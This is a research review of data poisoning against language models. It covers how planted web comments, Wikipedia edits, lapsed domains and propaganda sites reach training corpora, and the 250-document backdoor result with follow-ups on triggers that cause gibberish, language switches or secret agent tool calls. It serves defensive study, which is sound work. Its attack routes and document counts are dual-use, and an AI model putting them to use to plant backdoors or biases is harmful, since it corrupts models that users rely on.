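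Human feedback looks harder to poison. To match Rando and Tramèr's 5% poisoning rate, one person would have to supply about 2,100 of 42,500 comparisons, or several people would have to work together. Rando and Tramèr think an attacker could plausibly control some of the data, because developers need so much of it and find it hard to check. They also mention the inexpensive precaution of having one annotator write the prompt and another compare the answers. In the Anthropic dataset they used, one person did both.

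The main objection, from Zhang and colleagues, is that companies often check this data by hand. How much a check helps depends on what the poisoned examples look like. If 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one is about 63%. The reviewer will probably notice an example in which an assistant explains how to commit a crime after an odd phrase, but a list of numbers would attract no attention, and neither would a favourable, correctly labelled film review of the kind that gave Wan and colleagues a 55.6% success rate.

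Later training is the other obstacle. Wan and colleagues tested models straight after instruction tuning, without the RLHF that often follows. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean training after the poison weakened the backdoor more than any amount of clean data mixed in with it. A backdoor planted in SFT data therefore has to survive any preference training and reinforcement learning that follow. An annotator's poisoned comparisons enter later, so the backdoor has less training to survive, but at least under RLHF the annotator needs far more poison.

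Activating the backdoor is comparatively easy, since the attacker can type the trigger or choose a celebrity's name that other people will type. The difficulty of getting poisoned examples into the dataset in the first place remains unmeasured. Wan, Rando, Souly, Bowen and their colleagues all inserted the examples themselves, so their success rates apply only to poison that has already got past whoever checks the data.

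## How much text placed on the web reaches a training corpus

An attacker who can only publish on the web must first get their text into a training corpus. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, has to find the page. The developer's software then extracts the readable text, removing menus and other clutter, and filters out pages that look like spam, are in an unwanted language or seem badly written.

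Research on which web pages end up in training corpora relies heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that releases a new crawl every month. Developers filtered it to make several open training corpora, including FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. Companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a page reached a commercial model's training data.

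### Datasets published as lists of web addresses

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied attackers who know in advance which pages a dataset uses. It examined ten image datasets, most of which pair each image with a caption. Such a dataset may be too large to share, and other people may own the images, so the maintainer publishes only a list of web addresses and each user downloads the images.

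An address may no longer lead to the image the maintainer saw, though the user trusts that it does. When a domain name's owner stops paying for it, the name lapses, and the next buyer decides what appears at its addresses. In 2023 an attacker could have spent $60 to gain control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each.

Older datasets were more exposed. Lapsed domains hosted about 6.5% of the images in a dataset from 2010, but only 0.3% of those in a large one from 2022. Some of the domains in COYO-700M had already lapsed by the day of its release, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year.

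The researchers bought a few lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, answering them only with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches pictures with text. They made 1,000 replacements for each target, or about 0.00025% of the dataset. For 60% of the targets, the model gave the target picture the wrong label they had chosen. Replacing a very small share of the training data can therefore affect an image model, but this result is little evidence about language models.

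Wikipedia's text reaches training data through regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which the site publishes instead of allowing crawlers to copy its live pages. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps any edit that is still in an article when it is copied. Attackers could predict when each article would be copied and edit it just before. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot.

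They made no edits to check this. The estimate is cautious about timing but leaves out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. The researchers acknowledge that these would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and datasets in those languages often depend more on Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a very small part of a modern English corpus. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

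After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes of their images. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. Users can therefore discard downloaded images whose hashes don't match the published ones. The researchers added this check as an option to the most widely used download program. They also told Wikipedia about the weakness in its snapshots and suggested ways to fix it.

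Hashes prevent this attack completely, but checking them strictly discards much of the dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless, because websites resize and re-encode images for ordinary reasons. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model.

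The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these protections, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first posted their findings.

Common Crawl is harder to protect. It stores the pages themselves, so everyone who downloads a crawl gets the same text, but nobody has checked that the pages were clean when the crawler collected them. A page can also change completely between two crawls for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users might trust only material that appears on many different sites, but leave the details to later work.

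### The chance that a comment survives

Graf and colleagues studied a less informed attacker, who posts comments on other people's web pages without knowing which pages a developer will use. They estimated the chance that such a comment ends up in a training corpus by splitting the process into steps and multiplying their probabilities.

Researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl by Common Crawl. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced the existing comments with planted text averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3.

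| Step | Pages that pass this step | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, for example on length and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, which gives the researchers' estimate:

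0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Their introduction gives 0.15% and does not explain the difference.

Most of the pages used to calculate the 0.13% fail at the first step because they have no comments. Once a comment is on a page, it has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus. The filters are applied to whole pages, so a comment is mostly kept or removed along with the text around it. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, and pages with their natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, a difference the researchers do not regard as significant.

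Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach that level, so the figure measures how much of the corpus is open to this route and is not a forecast of how much would be poisoned. It counts a page as poisoned even if the attacker adds only one short comment, so the poisoned share of tokens would be much lower. A small number of pages could still matter, since about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining.

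The first of the estimate's three main limits is that the researchers simulated the posting to avoid harming real websites. They assumed an attacker could post on every page with comments, but many sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show. In their sample, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. The true share of usable pages is therefore probably below 3.4%.

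They also used Common Crawl as a stand-in for AI companies' crawlers, which may visit different pages and revisit them more or less often. They tested only the Dolma 3 filters, and other developers' filters could give a very different result.

Advertisements do not help an attacker. Advertising networks also place outsiders' text on other people's pages, but the page contains only an empty slot, which a script fills when somebody opens the page in a browser. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Using the same method, Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages.

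They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the slots now filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was all automatic topic suggestions and stray code, not text from advertisers.

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poison, using one rewriting model and 257 to 310 poisoned documents of each kind.

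| Planted text | What the researchers looked for after rewriting | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful request with a trigger, followed by a compliant answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A question with a trigger, followed by random characters | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| A question with a trigger, followed by an exact repetition of the question | The repetition | 1.0% |

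Rewriting therefore works against backdoors that depend on an odd string, but leaves most planted opinions in place. The harmful answers also survived in 70% of the documents that contained them. A model trained on the rewritten text could still learn something harmful from these answers, but it would rarely see the trigger meant to control the behaviour, because rewriting removed most of the triggers.

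### Deliberately wrong text in the archive

Opponents of AI have already put text online to interfere with crawlers, so researchers can check what happens outside a simulation. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the output of two kinds of software. One traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. The other supplies text and code that reads normally but contains deliberate errors.

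The researchers followed online discussions to eight sites that were supposed to serve such material. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 different documents from three of them. It saved none from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because the site used a script to load its text. The three sites that contributed documents all belonged to people who had developed the software, and the only independent site running the error-producing service did not appear in the archive.

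Common Crawl saved 36 pages from one maze in two 2025 crawls that FineWeb's developers used. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million resulting FineWeb documents and found one of the 36 pages. Their own copy of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the pages archived from this maze, which would predict about one page in 36. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that simulated filtering like that used by Graf and colleagues can give realistic results. It doesn't test Graf and colleagues' estimate for posting, because the maze's owner controlled the whole site.

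The share of text that gets through also depends heavily on the choice of filters. When the researchers ran the deliberately wrong text through three sets of filters used for open corpora, DCLM's kept 0.1% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and C4's kept 50.8%. The 5.5% that Graf and colleagues measured with Dolma 3 could therefore be far too high or too low as an estimate for another developer.

People who checked a sample of this text by hand found errors in 68% of the documents, including invented facts and broken logic. The filters that removed the text mostly did so because it resembled technical documentation, not because of these errors, and they discarded genuine documentation at an even higher rate. DCLM's quality classifier, a program trained to recognise good pages, scored 42.6% of the erroneous text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

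The service's wrong code survived filtering at an even higher rate. A set of filters used for open code datasets kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source code. This result applies only if somebody uploads the code to public repositories, because such datasets do not take code from ordinary web pages.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested examples from three published poisoning attacks against clean versions of the same texts. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Filters remove a lot of planted text, mainly because they remove a lot of all text. The researchers didn't train any models on the material, so its effect on a model is unknown.

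### The Pravda network and other state media

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish enormous numbers of articles. Researchers suspect that its operators mainly want to influence language models. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl for the network's English pages. The archive contained 37 of them in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

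That is still a tiny share of an archive that adds about 2 billion pages with each release, but DFRLab expects it to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is plausible for topics few other sources cover. The audit could not test it because the model used, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, has training data that ends in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. The pages also had to pass any filters a developer used.

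To see whether earlier propaganda had reached the model, DFRLab gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it could continue the text word for word. The results varied:

- The model reproduced almost all of an article from January 2023 by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which falsely alleged that the United States and Ukraine ran biological weapons laboratories. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year.
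- It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It also reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Their sites load articles with a script, so the archived pages were empty. It did reproduce a press release connected with the firms, which was ordinary page text.

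A model that recites a distinctive article was almost certainly trained on it, though perhaps from a copy on another site. A model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it. The Doppelgänger pages may have been filtered out, or they may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise them. DFRLab did not test whether models repeat an article's claims when asked about its subject, which is different from reciting the article when given its opening.

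A planted narrative is also not a backdoor, because it has no trigger. If the Pravda articles changed a model at all, they would change its answers to everyone who asked about those topics, so testers could find the bias by asking ordinary questions. DFRLab cites the finding about 250 documents as evidence of the danger, but that experiment trained models to react to a specific trigger. It doesn't show how many articles would change a model's answers on a topic.

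Chatbots can also repeat propaganda without having trained on it, because many of them search the web before answering. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants find their sources.

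The Global Disinformation Index brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness on subjects that mainstream news does not cover. Two models that searched the web repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers to questions on these subjects. A company can fix this by blocking the sites from search results, but this would not affect text that a model has already trained on.

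The evidence that state media affects models through training is stronger for Chinese news than for the Pravda network. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) compared an open corpus with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. It found long matching passages in 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese documents, or about 3.1 million. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%.

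The researchers then continued pretraining a 13B Llama model on scripted news, followed by ordinary post-training in English. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same events and random Chinese web pages had a smaller effect in the same direction. The extra training contained only the chosen articles and came at the end of pretraining, so the same number of articles scattered through a full corpus could have a much smaller effect.

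Waight and colleagues compare this influence to data poisoning but think it has probably been unintentional so far. A government that floods the web with its own articles and censors others changes the training data even if it has never considered language models.

The share of state media in a corpus also depends on what other publishers do. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) counted pages from state-funded and state-run outlets, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, in FineWeb, where every page has already passed the filters. These outlets supplied 0.36% of FineWeb's English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but the share of those pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%.

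Most of the recent rise in state media's share came after independent outlets stopped letting crawlers copy their pages. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, but the trend is similar with the 2022 classifications. State media's share is much larger in languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb. Graf and colleagues expect such languages to be easier to poison because there is less other text to dilute what an attacker adds.

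### Defences for each route

Researchers have proposed a different defence for each way into the data.

| Route | Proposed defence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Changed content at an address on a dataset's list | Check each download against a hash of the original (Carlini and colleagues) | Also rejects harmless changes |
| Edits to Wikipedia just before a snapshot | Copy articles in random order, or delay the snapshot and apply later corrections (Carlini and colleagues) | Misses edits that no editor notices |
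| Comments on other people's pages | Treat comments separately from the main text, record where text came from, and compare snapshots of the same page (Graf and colleagues) | May remove useful discussion |
| Whole sites of propaganda | Audit public archives and remove known sources (DFRLab) | Copies appear on other sites |
| Whole sites of deliberately wrong text or code | Use public reports of such sites, and check facts and code (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) | Accurate checking is slow |

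Wikipedia could keep much more vandalism out of its published snapshots by holding each one for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections. Of the bad edits that editors eventually catch, Carlini and colleagues estimate that about half are reversed within five minutes and 90% within a day. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect an estimated 89.5% of them from a single malicious edit, if the attacker did not keep restoring it.

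Defences against planted comments lower different factors in the multiplication. Websites can lower the first factor, 0.034, by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and removing repetitive messages. Developers can lower the second, 0.719, by stripping out comments during text extraction. Because the factors are multiplied, bringing any one of them close to zero would keep nearly all planted comments out of the training corpus.

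Removing every comment would also discard some good text, since people often correct an article or answer questions below it. Graf and colleagues suggest the milder option of filtering comments for quality separately, so that bad comments no longer pass just because they appear under a good article. A developer could also give less weight to pages where anybody can post without an account. That requires recording where each text came from and who could have written it.

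A developer could compare snapshots to flag pages that have gained comments since the previous crawl. Most new comments are harmless, so it would be better to inspect the flagged pages more closely than to delete them. The researchers have not tested any of these proposals, so nobody yet knows how much poison and how much good text they would remove.

Blocking known sources is simple but incomplete. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. A list of banned sites would miss the rest, which were elsewhere on the web. Trusting only material that appears on many sites could still admit material from a network like Pravda, which has many sites of its own.

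Checking content for accuracy would also catch copies, but automated checks are not yet good enough. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects that human annotators had found in the deliberately wrong text and code. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92 on a similar scale.

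## The finding that about 250 documents suffice at every model size tested

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reported that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining corpus were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of four sizes. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier pretraining experiments had given the attacker a fixed percentage of the corpus, which for a large model means an enormous number of documents.

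### The 72 models

The team pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a given amount of computing. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion.

Model size and the amount of clean data increase together in this series, so the results are hard to interpret by themselves. If larger models learn faster from poisoned documents but extra clean data weakens the poison's effect, the two effects could cancel out and make the number of poisoned documents needed look constant. To separate these effects, the researchers also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and on twice the usual amount of data.

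That made eight combinations of model and dataset. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each, at random positions, and trained every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

The backdoor was a "denial-of-service" attack, taken from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, that makes the model write gibberish after it reads a trigger phrase. Anthropic suggests in its account of the study that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless whenever they retrieve a page from it. The researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. A backdoor that inserts flawed code is harder to study because nobody can reliably test for it until the model has been trained further to write code.

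### Perplexity and the threshold for success

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which reflects how improbable the tokens of a text are to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of each token, given the text before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity is 30, as if the model were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because it is fairly predictable, while random tokens have very high perplexity.

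Each model continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger added and once without. The researchers compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. After reading the outputs, they judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded, and they counted that as a successful attack.

The table shows the results for the models trained on the standard amount of data. The figures are approximate because they come from Anthropic's charts.

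| Poisoned documents | Outcome | Rise in perplexity at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Failed at every size | None |
| 250 | Worked at every size | About 240 for the 600M model, 400 to 500 for the others |
| 500 | Worked at every size | About 355 to 460 |

Without the trigger, the perplexity of the two largest models' text stayed below about 30. A rise of 200 is therefore like going from choosing among 30 equally likely tokens to choosing among 230, far past the threshold. These figures are averages over 300 continuations, so they don't give an attack success rate (ASR). The same average could result if nearly every continuation degraded, or if some turned into complete nonsense while others stayed normal.

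Doubling the poison from 250 to 500 documents made the backdoor appear earlier in training but did not clearly make it stronger. In the successful runs, perplexity began to climb after the model had seen between 100 and 200 poisoned documents. That would explain why 100 documents failed, since those models finished training at about the point where the backdoor starts to form. It also means 250 is not a precise minimum. The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, and fewer than 250 might have worked.

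The backdoor took longest to appear in the 600M model and ended up weakest there. The number of documents needed was still nearly constant, in the sense that 250 were enough for every model to cross the threshold.

### Absolute count against percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the 600M model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13B model's 260 billion. If success depended on the percentage, an attacker would need about 9.1 million tokens, or roughly 5,400 documents, to do as well against the larger model. Poisoning 0.1% of that model's corpus, the rate Zhang and colleagues assumed, would take about 155,000 documents.

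If the number of poisoned documents needed is fixed, an attacker does not have to write more of them when a developer collects more training data. Souly and colleagues argue that larger datasets even help the attacker, because they draw on more sources where an outsider could have planted poisoned documents.

The researchers suggest that dilution matters so little because larger models learn faster, citing evidence that includes the results of Bowen and colleagues. Faster learning would offset the extra clean data in the main series. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model of fixed size also needed about the same number of documents when trained on half or twice the usual data.

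In a Hacker News comment, SoftTalker offered a simpler explanation. If the trigger appears only in the attacker's documents, the size of the rest of the corpus should hardly matter, because clean text never shows the model what normally follows the trigger and so doesn't directly contradict the poison. The pretraining experiments did not test this by varying how often the trigger appeared in clean text, but it is plausible. If it is right, the finding may not extend to planted opinions, because an attacker who wants a model to prefer one company to another has to compete with everything else on the web about those companies.

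### Switching from English to German

Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. Unlike gibberish, which is a general breakdown of the model's output, this switch requires a specific change and leaves the text coherent. They used the 6.9B model from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training, along with the optimiser state. They could therefore resume the original pretraining partway through and add poison, instead of training models from scratch.

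The researchers resumed training from a checkpoint halfway through and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates, even though those trained at lower rates had seen much more clean text. The equation fitted to the Pythia results did not include dataset size. For fine-tuning, the same method had given a very weak dependence on dataset size.

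They also tested whether the amount of clean text the model had seen before the poison mattered. They took copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end, held the learning rate constant, and trained each on batches of only poison. All three switched language reliably after four batches.

Each of those batches held 1,024 samples, so the models had seen about 4,100 poisoned samples by then, far more than 250. The number needed stayed constant as the clean data varied, but it depended on the behaviour and on how the researchers delivered the poison.

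Another set of runs varied how the poison was spread through training. Poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing of poisoned batches made little difference. When each poisoned batch contained more poisoned samples, the model had to train on more of them in total to reach the same attack success rate.

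The researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Each batch produces only one update, however much poison it contains. The effect appeared only when batches contained many poisoned samples. It would rarely matter to an attacker who writes web pages, because 250 documents scattered through 260 billion tokens would mostly fall into different batches.

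The models almost never switched language without a trigger. At first they sometimes reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, but this largely stopped during later clean training. On standard benchmarks, a poisoned model's scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues measured how long the German backdoor lasted by continuing pretraining on clean text alone. In one test, an almost fully trained model received five poisoned batches and then finished pretraining on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly and roughly logarithmically, so each equal drop took more training than the last.

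The clean training was short, however. The longer tests ran for at least 1,700 steps, or a little over 1% of a full Pythia run. Models poisoned in different ways also lost the backdoor at different speeds, although all of them started with a success rate near 100%. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger one by the end. The researchers had only three such cases and drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

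More targeted training worked much better. The researchers trained the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, the same stand-in for safety training they used on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack's success rate dropped almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction tuning. Here too, the researchers knew which behaviour to train against.

The pretraining experiments therefore show that a model can learn a backdoor from very little poisoned data, but not that the backdoor would survive in a finished assistant. The gibberish models never went through post-training, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a realistic version of it. They describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training as inconclusive.

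### Limits of the result and how others repeated it

The models in the study had at most 13 billion parameters and were trained on at most 260 billion tokens, while pretraining corpora now run to trillions. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the length used in the study would be about 0.000004% of the text. That is nearly 40 times less than the smallest share that produced a backdoor in the study. The number of documents needed did not rise with model size across the range tested, which is a reason to expect the pattern to continue, but Anthropic says it is unclear how far it will hold.

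The behaviours were also about as simple as a backdoor can be. Anthropic limits its claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant flawed code or bypass a model's safety training. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

Finally, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. Measurements by Graf and colleagues suggest that most text an outsider publishes never enters the training data, so an attacker would have to publish far more than 250 documents to get 250 included. Rewriting web pages before training also removes nearly all poison of this kind.

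Much of the press coverage left out at least one of these limits. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* that the same few files had affected "the largest models on the market", which nobody had tested. Nolan did make clear that the backdoor only produced gibberish and was unlikely to be a serious risk in leading models.

TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* claimed that such attacks can "shatter even today's most advanced LLMs". It also listed Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models that produced gibberish, but the team used those two in separate fine-tuning experiments, where the poison taught them other behaviours. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* was more careful and gave the range of model sizes.

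Some of the sweeping language came from the research team as well as from journalists. In an announcement of the work by Souly and colleagues, Oxford described the vulnerability as arising "regardless of model size or training data volume". Anthropic stated flatly that model size does not matter for poisoning success, although the introduction to its account limits the finding to the team's own set-up. The AI Security Institute used a more accurate phrase, "every model we tested", in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*.

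Academic papers have cited the 250-document figure both with and without a caveat about its scope. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey, reports that 250 documents suffice to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but does not mention in that passage that the backdoor only produced gibberish, so a reader could easily take the figure to apply to any backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explicitly warns against that reading. It argues that the experiment makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible, but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

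### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Later experiments mostly support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data, but the number needed varies widely. Most of these experiments used fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining.

*SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a tool, using 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4B Qwen model. Each run had 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted as successful if the backdoor's attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate.

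The study also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, but not how strong it became. Similarly, the gibberish models trained on 500 poisoned documents ended up no worse than most of those trained on 250. The model learned from the clean data to misbehave only when the trigger was present. If there was more poison than clean data, the backdoor was no longer hidden. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, however, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the original.

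*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a case in which adding clean data did weaken a backdoor. The planted behaviour was to answer in German when the user had a particular name. With 1,500 poisoned examples, adding clean data made little difference, and the success rate peaked at between 42% and 62% in every run, even with 400,000 clean examples. With only 500, extra clean data weakened the behaviour once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. More clean data may therefore protect a developer only when the attacker has barely enough poisoned examples.

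Some results in *Homeopathic Learning* also fit poorly with the idea that a model mainly needs enough separate updates. Training with small batches produced no backdoor, although these runs made 2 to 16 times as many updates as those with larger batches. The experiments used fine-tuning and a different behaviour, so they do not refute the suggestion about pretraining. But they show that the number of poisoned examples needed can depend on the batch size, which a data-only attacker neither chooses nor knows.

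| Planted behaviour | Stage | Too few | Enough for some success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 | 250 |
| Secret tool call, Qwen 4B (*SilentCall*) | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 |
| German for one name, Qwen 8B (*Homeopathic Learning*) | Fine-tuning | 400 | 500 |
| German for one name, Gemma 4B (*Homeopathic Learning*) | Fine-tuning | 750 | 1,500, with a peak of 4.7% on average |

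The last two rows show that the number of poisoned examples needed for the same kind of behaviour can vary a lot between models. The Gemma model reached an average peak of 42.7% with 3,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 30,000. It needed several times as many poisoned examples as the Qwen model, despite having less clean data to dilute them. The comparison is not exact, because the Qwen dataset had 100,000 clean examples.

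The closest later test in pretraining, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a much more ambitious attack, which was to make a finished agent run an attacker's command. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at all three model sizes. The agents had also gone through full post-training, so the failure may reflect the harder behaviour, the later training or both. This doesn't contradict the original result, but it shows that 250 documents are not always enough for a working backdoor.

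### Theories of why so little poison is enough

The finding has also prompted theoretical work. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, a model small enough to solve exactly. The attacker poisons a share π of one class by shifting those points in a certain direction, which acts as the trigger, and giving them the wrong label. The question is how large the shift α must be for the attack to succeed.

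The paper compares two kinds of learning. If the neuron can only reweight fixed features, it detects the trigger through the change in the data's average, and the necessary trigger strength grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of the data. If it can develop a new feature, it can learn a dedicated detector for the trigger, and the necessary strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth then requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, instead of 10 times. Experiments on small image datasets also showed that networks that learn features need weaker triggers.

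This may help explain why neural networks are so easy to poison, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same across model sizes. The analysis assumes unlimited training data, so it covers the share of examples that are poisoned but not their number. It also predicts that a smaller poisoned share requires a stronger trigger. The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller in the 13B model's data than in the 600M model's, so by this rule the larger model should have needed a trigger about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout, and it worked at least as well on the larger model.

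Another study found that the percentage does matter for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with various shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. They did not measure a backdoor. The damage roughly followed a power law:

increase in perplexity ≈ *C* × (poisoning rate)^*a*

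Here the increase is relative to a matching clean model, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. If *a* were 2, cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth would cut the increase to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, *a* would generally be exactly 2. The values they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length. Most of the paper develops a theory to explain these values.

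The two findings are compatible because a larger corpus can protect a model's general quality even if it doesn't protect the model against backdoors. Every document in the corpus affects how well the model predicts ordinary text, so a little corrupted text among a great deal of clean text does little general harm. A backdoor affects only what follows the trigger, and the attacker's documents may be the only training examples that contain it.

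### Why the team published but withheld its code and data

Souly and colleagues published their results but withheld their code and data because these might have helped someone carry out an attack. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that publishing the results could still encourage attackers. They argue that the added risk is limited because the attacks were already in the literature, other researchers had argued that poisoning the web was practical, and the study does not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic post-training.

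They also argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Developers are unlikely to look for an attack they believe is impossible. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, told Nolan that defenders should stop relying on dataset size for protection.

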